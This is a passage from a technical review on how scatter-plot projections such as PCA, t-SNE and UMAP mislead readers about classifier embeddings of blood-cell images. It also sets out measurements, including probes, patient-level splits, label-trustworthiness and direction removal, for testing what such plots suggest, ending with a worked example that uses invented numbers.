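| Compare densities | Which cell type varies most? | PCA, MDS |

The fifth task is the usual one in diagnostic imaging. Jeon and colleagues note that researchers commonly perform it to show how a supervised model distinguishes its classes. Under their scheme, a PCA plot coloured by true cell type suits this task, while using a t-SNE plot is a misuse because it exaggerates the distance between classes. Cashman and colleagues would criticise the same PCA plot if a researcher used it to look for new clusters. The two surveys, which share an author, Hyeon Jeon, don't really conflict, because their judgements apply to different uses of the plot.

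Some rows of the table have weaker evidence than others. Bergam and colleagues' proof about extreme outliers counts against using t-SNE to find them, and a user study that Jeon and colleagues cite in favour of PCA for comparing distances between clusters had mixed results.

Jeon and colleagues chart how often researchers misused each method but do not state an overall share. t-SNE had the most cases of misuse, while UMAP had the highest rate relative to its use. They put the rate for PCA and MDS at around 50%, so at least about half of the papers that used UMAP must have used it for an unsuitable task. These rates depend heavily on the definition of misuse. No method in the table suits every task, so a system that uses one plot both to find clusters and to compare them counts as a misuse whichever of these methods it uses. The exact rates are probably less reliable than the broader conclusion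 that researchers often use one plot for more tasks than any single method suits.

The survey found a similar pattern among papers published since 2016 and among those published since 2019, the years when two influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared. In 44% of all the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of method.

### Why researchers choose the plots they do

To find out why, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use these methods, six in visual analytics and six in other fields, including computer vision and bioinformatics. Four knew of no methods other than t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those could hardly tell the three apart. Five had followed other researchers' recommendations, and two had asked ChatGPT. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method.

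Eight of the 12 had tuned the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get plots that were easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did. The tuning is the most important finding for readers of published plots. If a researcher tries several settings and keeps the one that separates the classes best, the separation is partly a result of that search.

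Readers can seldom check for this in published papers. Authors usually name their software but not settings such as perplexity, according to Cashman and colleagues, who attribute the omission mostly to the use of default values. The interviews suggest that an unreported setting isn't always a default. PCA leaves less room for such a search, but a researcher can still choose whether to standardise the features and which pair of components to show.

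Jeon and colleagues also asked eight specialists why published warnings had not worked. All eight agreed that misuse persists, which is unsurprising because the team recruited them from researchers who had published on the problem. Five said the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP makes alternatives harder to try. Two suspected that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters. In *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on unreliable projections and found that researchers had mostly proposed new techniques and had done far less work on how to interpret or evaluate them.

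In an earlier version of the article on misuse, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) somewhat reluctantly suggested letting software choose the best projection for a given task. The 2026 version instead proposes partial automation, in which software would handle repetitive work and warn about doubtful settings, while the researcher would make the final choice. The team worries that people who never choose a projection will not learn to spot a bad one.

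Either version could reduce the hand-tuning of plots to make them attractive, provided the software optimises how accurately the plot represents the full data. Neither would help if the features themselves are misleading. If a network has separated leukaemia from healthy blood using differences between scanners, a better projection will show that separation more accurately, and the reader will still mistake it for a difference caused by disease.

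### What people see in a projection

In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested 60 people, mostly computer science graduate students, on plots of eight datasets made with 12 methods. All the points were grey in the main test. Participants drew a loop around each cluster they saw, and the researchers scored the precision and recall of these selections against the true classes.

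UMAP did best, with 89% precision and recall, followed by t-SNE with 85% for both. Across all 12 methods, precision averaged 69% and recall 67%. People can therefore recover real classes from these plots quite well, even without colour.

The test favoured t-SNE and UMAP in some ways. A separate group of 20 students, who knew the number and size of the classes, had picked the best setting for each method that had one to tune, and PCA had none. Xia and colleagues also chose datasets whose classes were visibly separate in at least one projection. No dataset lacked clusters, so the study couldn't measure how often people see clusters that aren't there. That error rate matters at least as much to someone judging a published t-SNE plot.

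People did much worse at finding the cluster nearest to a given one, with an average precision of 32%. UMAP had the highest precision, at 44%, compared with 39% for PCA, but PCA had much higher recall (74% against 54%). Xia and colleagues had expected PCA to do best and rejected that hypothesis. The advice to use PCA for distances between clusters rests on this mixed result, but measurements of how well each method preserves distances support it better.

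Participants also ranked the plots by how well they separated clusters, and UMAP and t-SNE again came first. The rankings correlated with accuracy in the first test (0.73 for precision and 0.76 for recall), which suggests that people's preferences are a fair guide to accuracy when the data contain real clusters.

In a user study, Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025, *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*) found that people choosing a projection for analysis were biased towards visually interesting ones, regardless of how faithfully they represented the data. The bias was stronger when colours marked the labels and when people had less time to look, both of which are common when someone skims a paper with a coloured plot. The study measured which projections people prefer, so it doesn't show directly that colour makes two given classes look further apart.

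*Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization* (2017) reports five studies in which, under some conditions, people judged the separation of classes in the same scatter plot differently depending on which plots they had seen earlier. The same effect might change how readers judge figures that show a mixed plot beside a cleaner one, such as features before and after training.

Colour also makes it hard to tell whether a reader would have found the groups without it. Xia and colleagues used grey points for this reason. Printing a grey copy next to the coloured plot would be an easy way to show which clusters are visible without the labels.

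### What carries over to cell images

The rates in these surveys are weak evidence about diagnostic cell imaging. Cashman and colleagues left medicine out of their close reading because they considered its use of these methods similar to that in biology. Even for biology as a whole, 20 papers are too few for a precise estimate. If a practice appeared in half of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

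Jeon and colleagues suspect that misuse is more common outside visual analytics, since researchers in that field should know the methods best. That is plausible, but visual analytics systems rely on projections for more tasks than a typical cell study does, so their designers have more chances to misuse them. A classifier paper may include a single plot and base its main claims on test accuracy.

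The perceptual findings probably carry over better, since pathologists and machine-learning researchers are presumably both drawn to clear clusters. But Xia and colleagues tested plots of 151 to 1,083 points with at most eight classes, and reading a plot of tens of thousands of cells in 21 colours is a different visual task.

A more basic limitation is that both surveys define misuse mainly as a mismatch between a plot and its data. By that definition, a PCA plot of a classifier's training images, coloured by diagnosis, could count as suitable even if the network had memorised its labels or relied on the stain. A survey of cell imaging would need to record whether the plotted patients' images were used in training, whether the colours show true or predicted labels, and whether the researchers checked if the same points also cluster by scanner or hospital. It would also need to record what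 they concluded from the plot, because an overstated caption does little harm if the paper's claims rest on other evidence.

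## Measurements that test what a plot suggests

People draw four claims from clusters in a plot: that the features separate the labels, that the separation holds for new patients, that it rests on biology, and that it shows how the model decides. A team can check these claims for its own plot, but each claim needs its own test. Most of the tests use the full list of features rather than the two plotted coordinates. Separate scores measure how faithfully the plot represents those features.

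### Separation, and what to compare it with

A linear probe and a nearest-neighbour test both measure how well classes separate in the full feature space. The nearest-neighbour test gives each held-out cell the majority label of its closest cells, for example the nearest 15. Only the probe can ignore directions that reflect only stain, so a high probe score with a low nearest-neighbour score suggests that the class signal is present but small compared with everything else that varies.

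*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether language models saw test questions during training, summarises the consensus that a probe's accuracy is informative only against a stated control. Low accuracy is weak evidence that a property is absent, since a nonlinear classifier or a probe on another layer might still detect it.

One control is the same network with random, untrained weights. Lampinen and colleagues experimented with an easy and a hard feature, and could decode the easy one from an untrained network's penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy. Stain colour and overall cell size may also be decodable from an untrained network. If a probe scores 0.90 on the untrained network and 0.93 on the trained one, the cell types are separable, but little of that separability comes from training. *Excess Separability* also recommends comparing the network with the strongest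 classifier that researchers can build from surface differences. For cells, that could be a classifier that receives only average colour, brightness and cell size.

Researchers can also shuffle the labels, but what this test shows depends on when they do it. Shuffling after training takes little compute, because researchers keep the trained network, shuffle the labels among the points and recalculate the silhouette score or probe accuracy many times. Almost any trained classifier scores higher with the original labels than with any of the shuffled ones. This shows only that the features are associated with the labels, and training creates that association even if the labels are meaningless. A network that had memorised random labels would pass the same test on its training images.

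The stronger version shuffles the labels and trains a new network on them with the same settings. This shows how much separation training produces when the labels are unrelated to the images. Memorisation experiments on photographs suggest that the new network's training images may form clusters as tight as the original's. If they do, the original plot of training images is not evidence that the network learned anything about cells. On held-out cells, the network trained on shuffled labels should score at chance and the original network well above it.

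Randomised labels can test the probe as well as the network. A probe's accuracy depends on both what the features encode and what the probe can learn by itself. *Excess Separability* credits Hewitt and Liang with introducing control tasks, which use random labels to help separate the two. A useful version for cell data would give each patient a random label shared by all of that patient's cells. If a probe can predict these labels for held-out cells, it must be using features that identify patients, and the test cells are not independent of the training cells.

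### One patient, many cells

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10 leukaemia patients and 10 healthy people each supply 100 cells, and an encoder captures nothing about leukaemia but a good deal about each person's slide. A team assigns 80% of the images at random to a reference set and diagnoses each remaining cell from its nearest neighbour. The neighbour comes from the same person 80% of the time, and then the diagnosis is always right. Otherwise it comes from one of the other 19 people at random, nine of whom share the diagnosis. The expected accuracy is

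$$0.8 + 0.2\times\frac{9}{19} = 89\%.$$

If the team instead leaves out one whole person at a time, accuracy is 9/19, or 47%.

A second encoder might recognise slides equally well but also capture the disease, so that a neighbour from another person has the right diagnosis 75% of the time. It would score 95% with a split by image and 75% with a split by patient. Splitting by image therefore inflates both encoders' scores and makes a useless encoder look nearly as good as a useful one. The inflation is usually smaller when the label is the cell type, because each patient supplies several types, but a patient's lymphocytes still share a stain and a scanner.

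The number of cells also overstates the amount of evidence. If each patient supplies $m$ cells, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two cells of one patient in whether the classifier gets them right, then $n$ cells are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 2,000 cells, 100 per patient and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 65. To get an honest margin of error, researchers should resample patients and not cells.

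Splitting the data by patient doesn't protect against a shortcut that all of a hospital's patients share. Researchers have to hold out an entire hospital for that, and the earlier audits found that scores can fall substantially when they do. The held-out hospital needs examples of every class, and it provides only one observation of how well the model works at a new hospital. Any step that learns from data, including the PCA and the choice of settings, should use only the training patients.

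### How faithful the picture is

Explained variance is the simplest measure of fidelity for PCA, but it doesn't show what the variance represents, as in the earlier stain example. The shape of the plotted cloud can mislead too. In *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction*, Roy (2021) applied PCA to points spread evenly through a five-dimensional cube, and the plot looked like a round Gaussian cloud. Roy attributes this to the statistical behaviour of the eigenvectors. A simpler explanation is that each component adds up several independent features, and such sums tend towards a bell curve whatever the distributions of the individual features. A shapeless cloud is therefore poor evidence that the embeddings have no structure.

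Venna and Kaski, in *Local multidimensional scaling*, define two scores for how well a plot keeps neighbours. Let $U_k(i)$ be the false neighbours of cell $i$, meaning those among its $k$ nearest in the plot but not in the full space. Let $r(i,j)$ be the rank of cell $j$ by distance from $i$ in the full space, with 1 for the nearest. For $N$ cells, trustworthiness is

$$T(k) = 1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big).$$

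With $k = 10$, a false neighbour that was really the 11th nearest adds 1 to the sum, and one that was the 300th nearest adds 290. Continuity counts the opposite error. It replaces $U_k(i)$ with the set $V_k(i)$ of true neighbours that the plot has pushed away, and uses their ranks $\hat r(i,j)$ in the plot:

$$C(k) = 1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in V_k(i)}\big(\hat r(i,j)-k\big).$$

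These scores are easy to overrate, because a completely random layout of many cells gets about 0.5, not 0. In the earlier example of four collapsed classes, suppose each class has 100 cells and the plot scrambles neighbours within each class. With $k=10$, the plot that shows all four classes has a trustworthiness of about 0.89, and the plot that puts lymphocytes and monocytes on the same spot still gets about 0.77. The scores also depend on $k$, and van der Hoorn and colleagues note that there is no clear rule for matching $k$ to the perplexity of t-SNE or the number of neighbours in UMAP.

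A plot can have perfect neighbour scores and still be useless for telling classes apart. In the PCA of the four cells A to D, trustworthiness and continuity are both 1 because the order of each cell's neighbours is unchanged. But if A and D are the lymphocytes, the plot omits the one feature that separates the classes. The scores don't reflect this loss because they are based on distances, which a low-variance feature hardly affects.

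### When classes are not clusters

*Classes are not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) argues that judging a plot by how well it separates the labelled classes rewards a method for separating classes that overlap in the data. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (Zhang, Zhong and Yuan, 2019) gives simple examples of labels that don't match clusters. The heights and weights of men and women form a single cloud, while wrist-sensor readings from people walking downstairs form roughly two clusters even though they all have the same label. In a synthetic dataset with three obvious clusters but two labels, a clustering algorithm got a perfect adjusted Rand index when it found two clusters, and only 0.50 when it found all three.

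Jeon and colleagues instead compare the separation in the plot with the separation in the full space. For each pair of classes, the researcher calculates a separation score between 0 and 1 in both. One option starts with the share of cells that lie closer to the other class's mean than to their own: if there are none the score is 1, and if half of them do it is 0. Write $M_{ij}$ for the score of classes $i$ and $j$ in the full space and $M'_{ij}$ for their score in the plot. Then

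$$\text{Label-Trustworthiness} = 1-\operatorname{mean}\big(\max(0,\,M_{ij}-M'_{ij})\big),$$

$$\text{Label-Continuity} = 1-\operatorname{mean}\big(\max(0,\,M'_{ij}-M_{ij})\big),$$

where each mean runs over all pairs of classes.

| Label-Trustworthiness | Label-Continuity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The plot shows about as much separation as the features have |
| Low | High | The plot hides separation |
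| High | Low | The plot exaggerates separation |

The two scores are unlikely to both be low, since a plot that merges some classes usually has less room to separate others. Jeon and colleagues rule out the silhouette score for this purpose because adding a constant to every distance changes it, and distances grow this way as dimensions are added.

A serious error can barely change the average when there are many classes. Four classes form six pairs, so if all four are perfectly separated in the embedding and the plot merges two of them, Label-Trustworthiness is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The 21 classes of the marrow collection form 210 pairs, and the same error gives 0.995. Researchers should report the scores for all pairs, or at least for the worst pair.

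Label-Continuity has a different weakness. Jeon and colleagues moved six synthetic clusters together in the full space while keeping the plot unchanged. The version based on class means dropped only just before the clusters coincided, while a version that also measures compactness dropped sooner. *LambdaLens* (2026), an audit of one setting in a related plotting method, uses Label-Trustworthiness for its main comparison because Label-Continuity is often close to its maximum. With the version based on means, two classes that barely separate in the full space already get the full score there, so the measure doesn't drop when a t-SNE plot exaggerates the gap between them. A high value therefore doesn't show that a wide gap in the plot is real.

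Both scores also assume compact classes. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, tested five classes that lay on nested spheres. The class means coincided, so the classes counted as overlapping under the label-based scores, and a random layout ranked best. The silhouette score was highest for UMAP, which had turned the spheres into separate blobs. Their index compares the angles between triples of points before and after projection, and it detects the nesting. A classifier that fits its training images can't have nested classes in its penultimate features, because a flat boundary can't separate a ball from a shell around it. The problem is more relevant to self-supervised encoders.

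A plot should also stay much the same when the sample changes. *LambdaLens* compares two layouts of the same points by centring both, rotating or reflecting one to match the other, and dividing the remaining root-mean-square distance between corresponding points by the spread of the reference layout. A researcher could fit PCA to several random halves of the patients, project the same cells each time and calculate this ratio for the resulting layouts. A value near 0 means that the layout depends little on which patients were sampled.

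### Looking at the cells

To find out whether a cluster has biological meaning, an expert has to look at the images. The images should be chosen by a rule, because hand-picked examples can support almost any interpretation. One reasonable rule is to take the cells nearest each class mean in the full embedding space, from different patients, along with cells whose neighbours mostly carry another label. The expert should see the images in random order, without knowing the cells' labels or positions in the plot.

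Border cells are the more informative group, and *KG-Neighbor* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort them. For each point whose label differs from that of its neighbours in the plot, a judge decides separately whether the content supports the assigned label and whether it supports the neighbours' label.

| Supports its own label | Supports the neighbours' label | Category |
|---|---|---|
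| Yes | No | Placement issue |
| No | Yes | Label issue |
| Yes | Yes | Boundary case |
| No | No | Unresolved |

Kim and colleagues used an AI model as the judge and tested the scheme on text and on photographs of birds and flowers. For blood cells the judge would presumably be a haematologist. A cell halfway between two stages of maturation would be a boundary case in any projection, as it should be.

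Researchers can also correlate the components with properties they measure directly, such as nuclear area, granularity, sharpness and background brightness. Correlations within one cell type are better evidence than correlations across all the cells, because a component that separates lymphocytes from monocytes will correlate with every property that differs between the two types, including ones the encoder doesn't use. Roy reports a correlation of −0.70 between the horizontal axis of a t-SNE plot of breast cancer data and a measure of size. That is a useful lead, but rotating the plot doesn't change the t-SNE objective, so the choice of horizontal axis is arbitrary. A more robust test would predict size from both coordinates together.

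### Concepts and local views

With thousands of features, a researcher may not know which property to measure. *CytoSAE* searches for candidates with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few "concepts" from a long list. The encoder, DinoBloom, divides each cell image into patches and gives each patch 768 numbers, $x$. The autoencoder turns these into 49,152 numbers, $z$, and then reconstructs $x$ from them as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

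$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the second term adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$ and so pushes most of them to zero. The researchers then collect the image patches that activate each entry most strongly. One concept, for example, picked out the granules of eosinophils in several collections, including bone marrow.

The team trained the autoencoder on 41,906 blood cells and applied it to data from 189 people, who either had one of four genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia or were healthy donors. A linear classifier given only each person's barcode of concepts reached a weighted F1 (F1 averaged across classes, weighted by class size) of 0.832 ± 0.044, similar to an earlier deep-learning system. The concepts therefore keep most of the diagnostic information, at least for people in this collection.

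It is less clear whether the concepts are biological. Experts examined the 50 concepts that most favoured each of two subtypes. They recognised 32 as specific to the subtype with the *CBFB::MYH11* gene fusion, but only 10 as specific to acute promyelocytic leukaemia, the disease that Sidhom and colleagues studied. The other 40 concepts for acute promyelocytic leukaemia could reflect signs that experts don't use, differences in staining, or ordinary cells that are more common in those patients. The study did not include a patient-by-patient check of the example images, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

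Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature a network computes reliably can have little variance. A sparse autoencoder could miss such a feature, because it learns by reconstruction and so should favour high-variance features, much as PCA does. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to the embedding, at right angles to the other concepts, and the autoencoder's own vector for it has length 1. The best activation $z$ minimises $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. This gives $z = a-\lambda/2$ if $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$ and zero otherwise. The autoencoder therefore shrinks every concept and drops the weakest ones, even if the diagnosis depends on them. The problem is milder than in a PCA plot, which keeps only two components, because the autoencoder can keep thousands of concepts. But the encoder may still represent a concept that the autoencoder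 misses.

In *P3CA* (Jamzad, Srikanthan and colleagues, 2026), the user draws a region on an image, and the software standardises the features and fits three principal components using only the patches inside it. It then applies those components to the whole image. The region is an area of tissue, not a part of the scatter plot, but the logic is the same as for refitting PCA within one class, because variation that is minor overall can dominate locally.

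On tissue from colorectal cancer, regions chosen this way showed 2.0 to 2.5 times as much variation as under ordinary PCA. This is weak evidence, because the method selects the directions that vary most in that region. In a much better test, Jamzad and colleagues froze the three components, trained a simple classifier on the three coordinates, and tested it on each of nine patients in turn. For smooth muscle, balanced accuracy with the encoder GigaPath was 49% under ordinary PCA, 84% with components from a matching region, and 48% with components from a region chosen for other tissue. GigaPath's embeddings therefore already contained information about smooth muscle that the ordinary PCA components missed. With nine patients and a margin of ±15 points, the size of the gain is uncertain, and another user might draw a different region.

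### Whether the model uses what a plot shows

None of these measurements shows that a model relies on a feature. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a two-part standard from neuroscience: the information must be reliably decodable, and intervening on it must change behaviour in the expected way. For the penultimate features, the algebra is simple. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1, such as the one that best distinguishes two scanners, and let $\mu$ be the mean of the features. Removing the direction replaces $h$ with

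$$h' = h-\big(u\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,u.$$

The gap between the scores of classes $k$ and $j$ then changes by

$$-\big(u\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,(w_k-w_j)\cdot u.$$

If $(w_k-w_j)\cdot u$ is zero for every pair of classes, shifting an embedding along $u$ changes no prediction. Cells from the two scanners can still lie far apart along $u$, so a probe would identify the scanner almost perfectly from a signal that has no effect on the predictions. Predictions can also depend on a signal that separates the embeddings only slightly, as with the hard feature in the earlier experiments. Signals in earlier layers pass through nonlinear steps, so researchers have to alter them there and run the rest of the network to measure their effect.

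If one hospital supplied the leukaemia slides and another the healthy ones, the direction $u$ estimated between hospitals also captures the difference between leukaemia and healthy slides, and removing it will harm even a model that doesn't rely on hospital differences. Estimating $u$ by comparing hospitals within a single cell type and diagnosis reduces this risk. A network can also carry the same signal along several directions, so removing one may change nothing even if the network uses that signal. Removing random directions of similar variance gives a baseline for how much any removal affects the model's performance.

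Sharma and Tapadiva removed directions that identified the image collection and then fitted new probes, which tests whether a classifier can do without those directions. To test whether an existing model uses a direction, researchers have to keep the model's weights fixed.

Changing the image avoids much of this difficulty. A team can recolour the stain or replace the background without altering the cell's structure, then count how many predictions change. This tests the whole network and doesn't require finding the right direction. However, artificial edits may not resemble a real change of scanner, so rescanning the same slides is better where possible.

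### A worked protocol

Every number in this example is invented. A team trains a network to recognise neutrophils, lymphocytes, monocytes, eosinophils and blasts, which are immature cells whose presence in the blood can indicate leukaemia. The team has 12,000 cells, split equally among the five types, from 60 patients at hospitals A and B. It uses the cells from 40 patients for training and keeps those from the other 20 for testing. Hospital B treats most of the leukaemia patients and supplied 90% of the blasts. The PCA plot of the test patients' cells, coloured by expert label, has five neat clusters, with some overlap between lymphocytes and monocytes.

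| Question | Measurement | Invented result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the features separate the labels? | Macro-F1 on test patients | 0.93 | Pass |
| | Probe on an untrained network | 0.55 | |
| | Network retrained on shuffled labels | 0.20 | |
| Does it hold for new patients? | Macro-F1, new patients at A and B | 0.93 | Pass |
| | Macro-F1, 15 patients at hospital C | 0.80 | Fail for blasts |
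| Is the picture faithful? | Explained variance | 47% | Pass, with one error |
| | Label-Trustworthiness; Label-Continuity | 0.96; 1.00 | |
| Is the separation biological? | Blinded expert agrees on central cells | 38 of 40 | Mixed |
| | Second component and background brightness, monocytes only | Correlation 0.58 | |
| Does the model use the hospital? | Blasts recognised, hospital direction removed | 94% falls to 70% | Fail for blasts |
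| | Blasts recognised, random direction removed | 94% falls to 93% | |

The team first tests separation. With five equally common classes, guessing would score about 0.20, and the network trained on shuffled labels scores the same on new patients. Its training images still form five tight clusters, so the team drops the plot of training images from the paper and keeps the plot of test patients.

Next it checks the overlap between lymphocytes and monocytes. Their separation score is 0.96 in the full space but 0.56 in the plot, while the scores for the other nine pairs hardly change. The average loss over all ten pairs is 0.04, which gives a Label-Trustworthiness of 0.96. The overlap comes from the projection, not the model, and plotting the third component would probably separate the two cell types.

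At hospital C, the F1 score averages 0.88 for the four mature cell types but is only 0.48 for blasts, which gives the overall score of 0.80. Testing on the 20 patients couldn't reveal this, because they came from hospitals A and B and had the same link between blasts and hospital as the training patients. The low score doesn't identify the cause, because hospital C might have unusual blasts.

The component that sets blasts apart in the plot correlates with background brightness, which can't be a property of a monocyte because the background lies outside the cell. The team estimates the direction between hospitals A and B from the four mature types only and removes it without retraining. The model then misses many more blasts, while its results for the other types change by less than a point.

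That direction might still reflect some biological differences, since patients at hospital B are sicker and their mature cells could look slightly abnormal. So the team recolours images of monocytes from hospital A patients without leukaemia to match the images from hospital B. The model then classifies 19% of these monocytes as blasts, up from 2%, although the structure of the cells has not changed.

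The team can now report that the features separate five cell types in new patients at two hospitals, and separate four of them fairly well at a third. It can't present the cluster of blasts as evidence that the network recognises immature cells, because part of that cluster's separation comes from hospital B's stain or scanner. Its next step is to collect blasts from hospital A, rescan some of hospital B's slides on hospital A's scanner, retrain the network and repeat the tests that failed.
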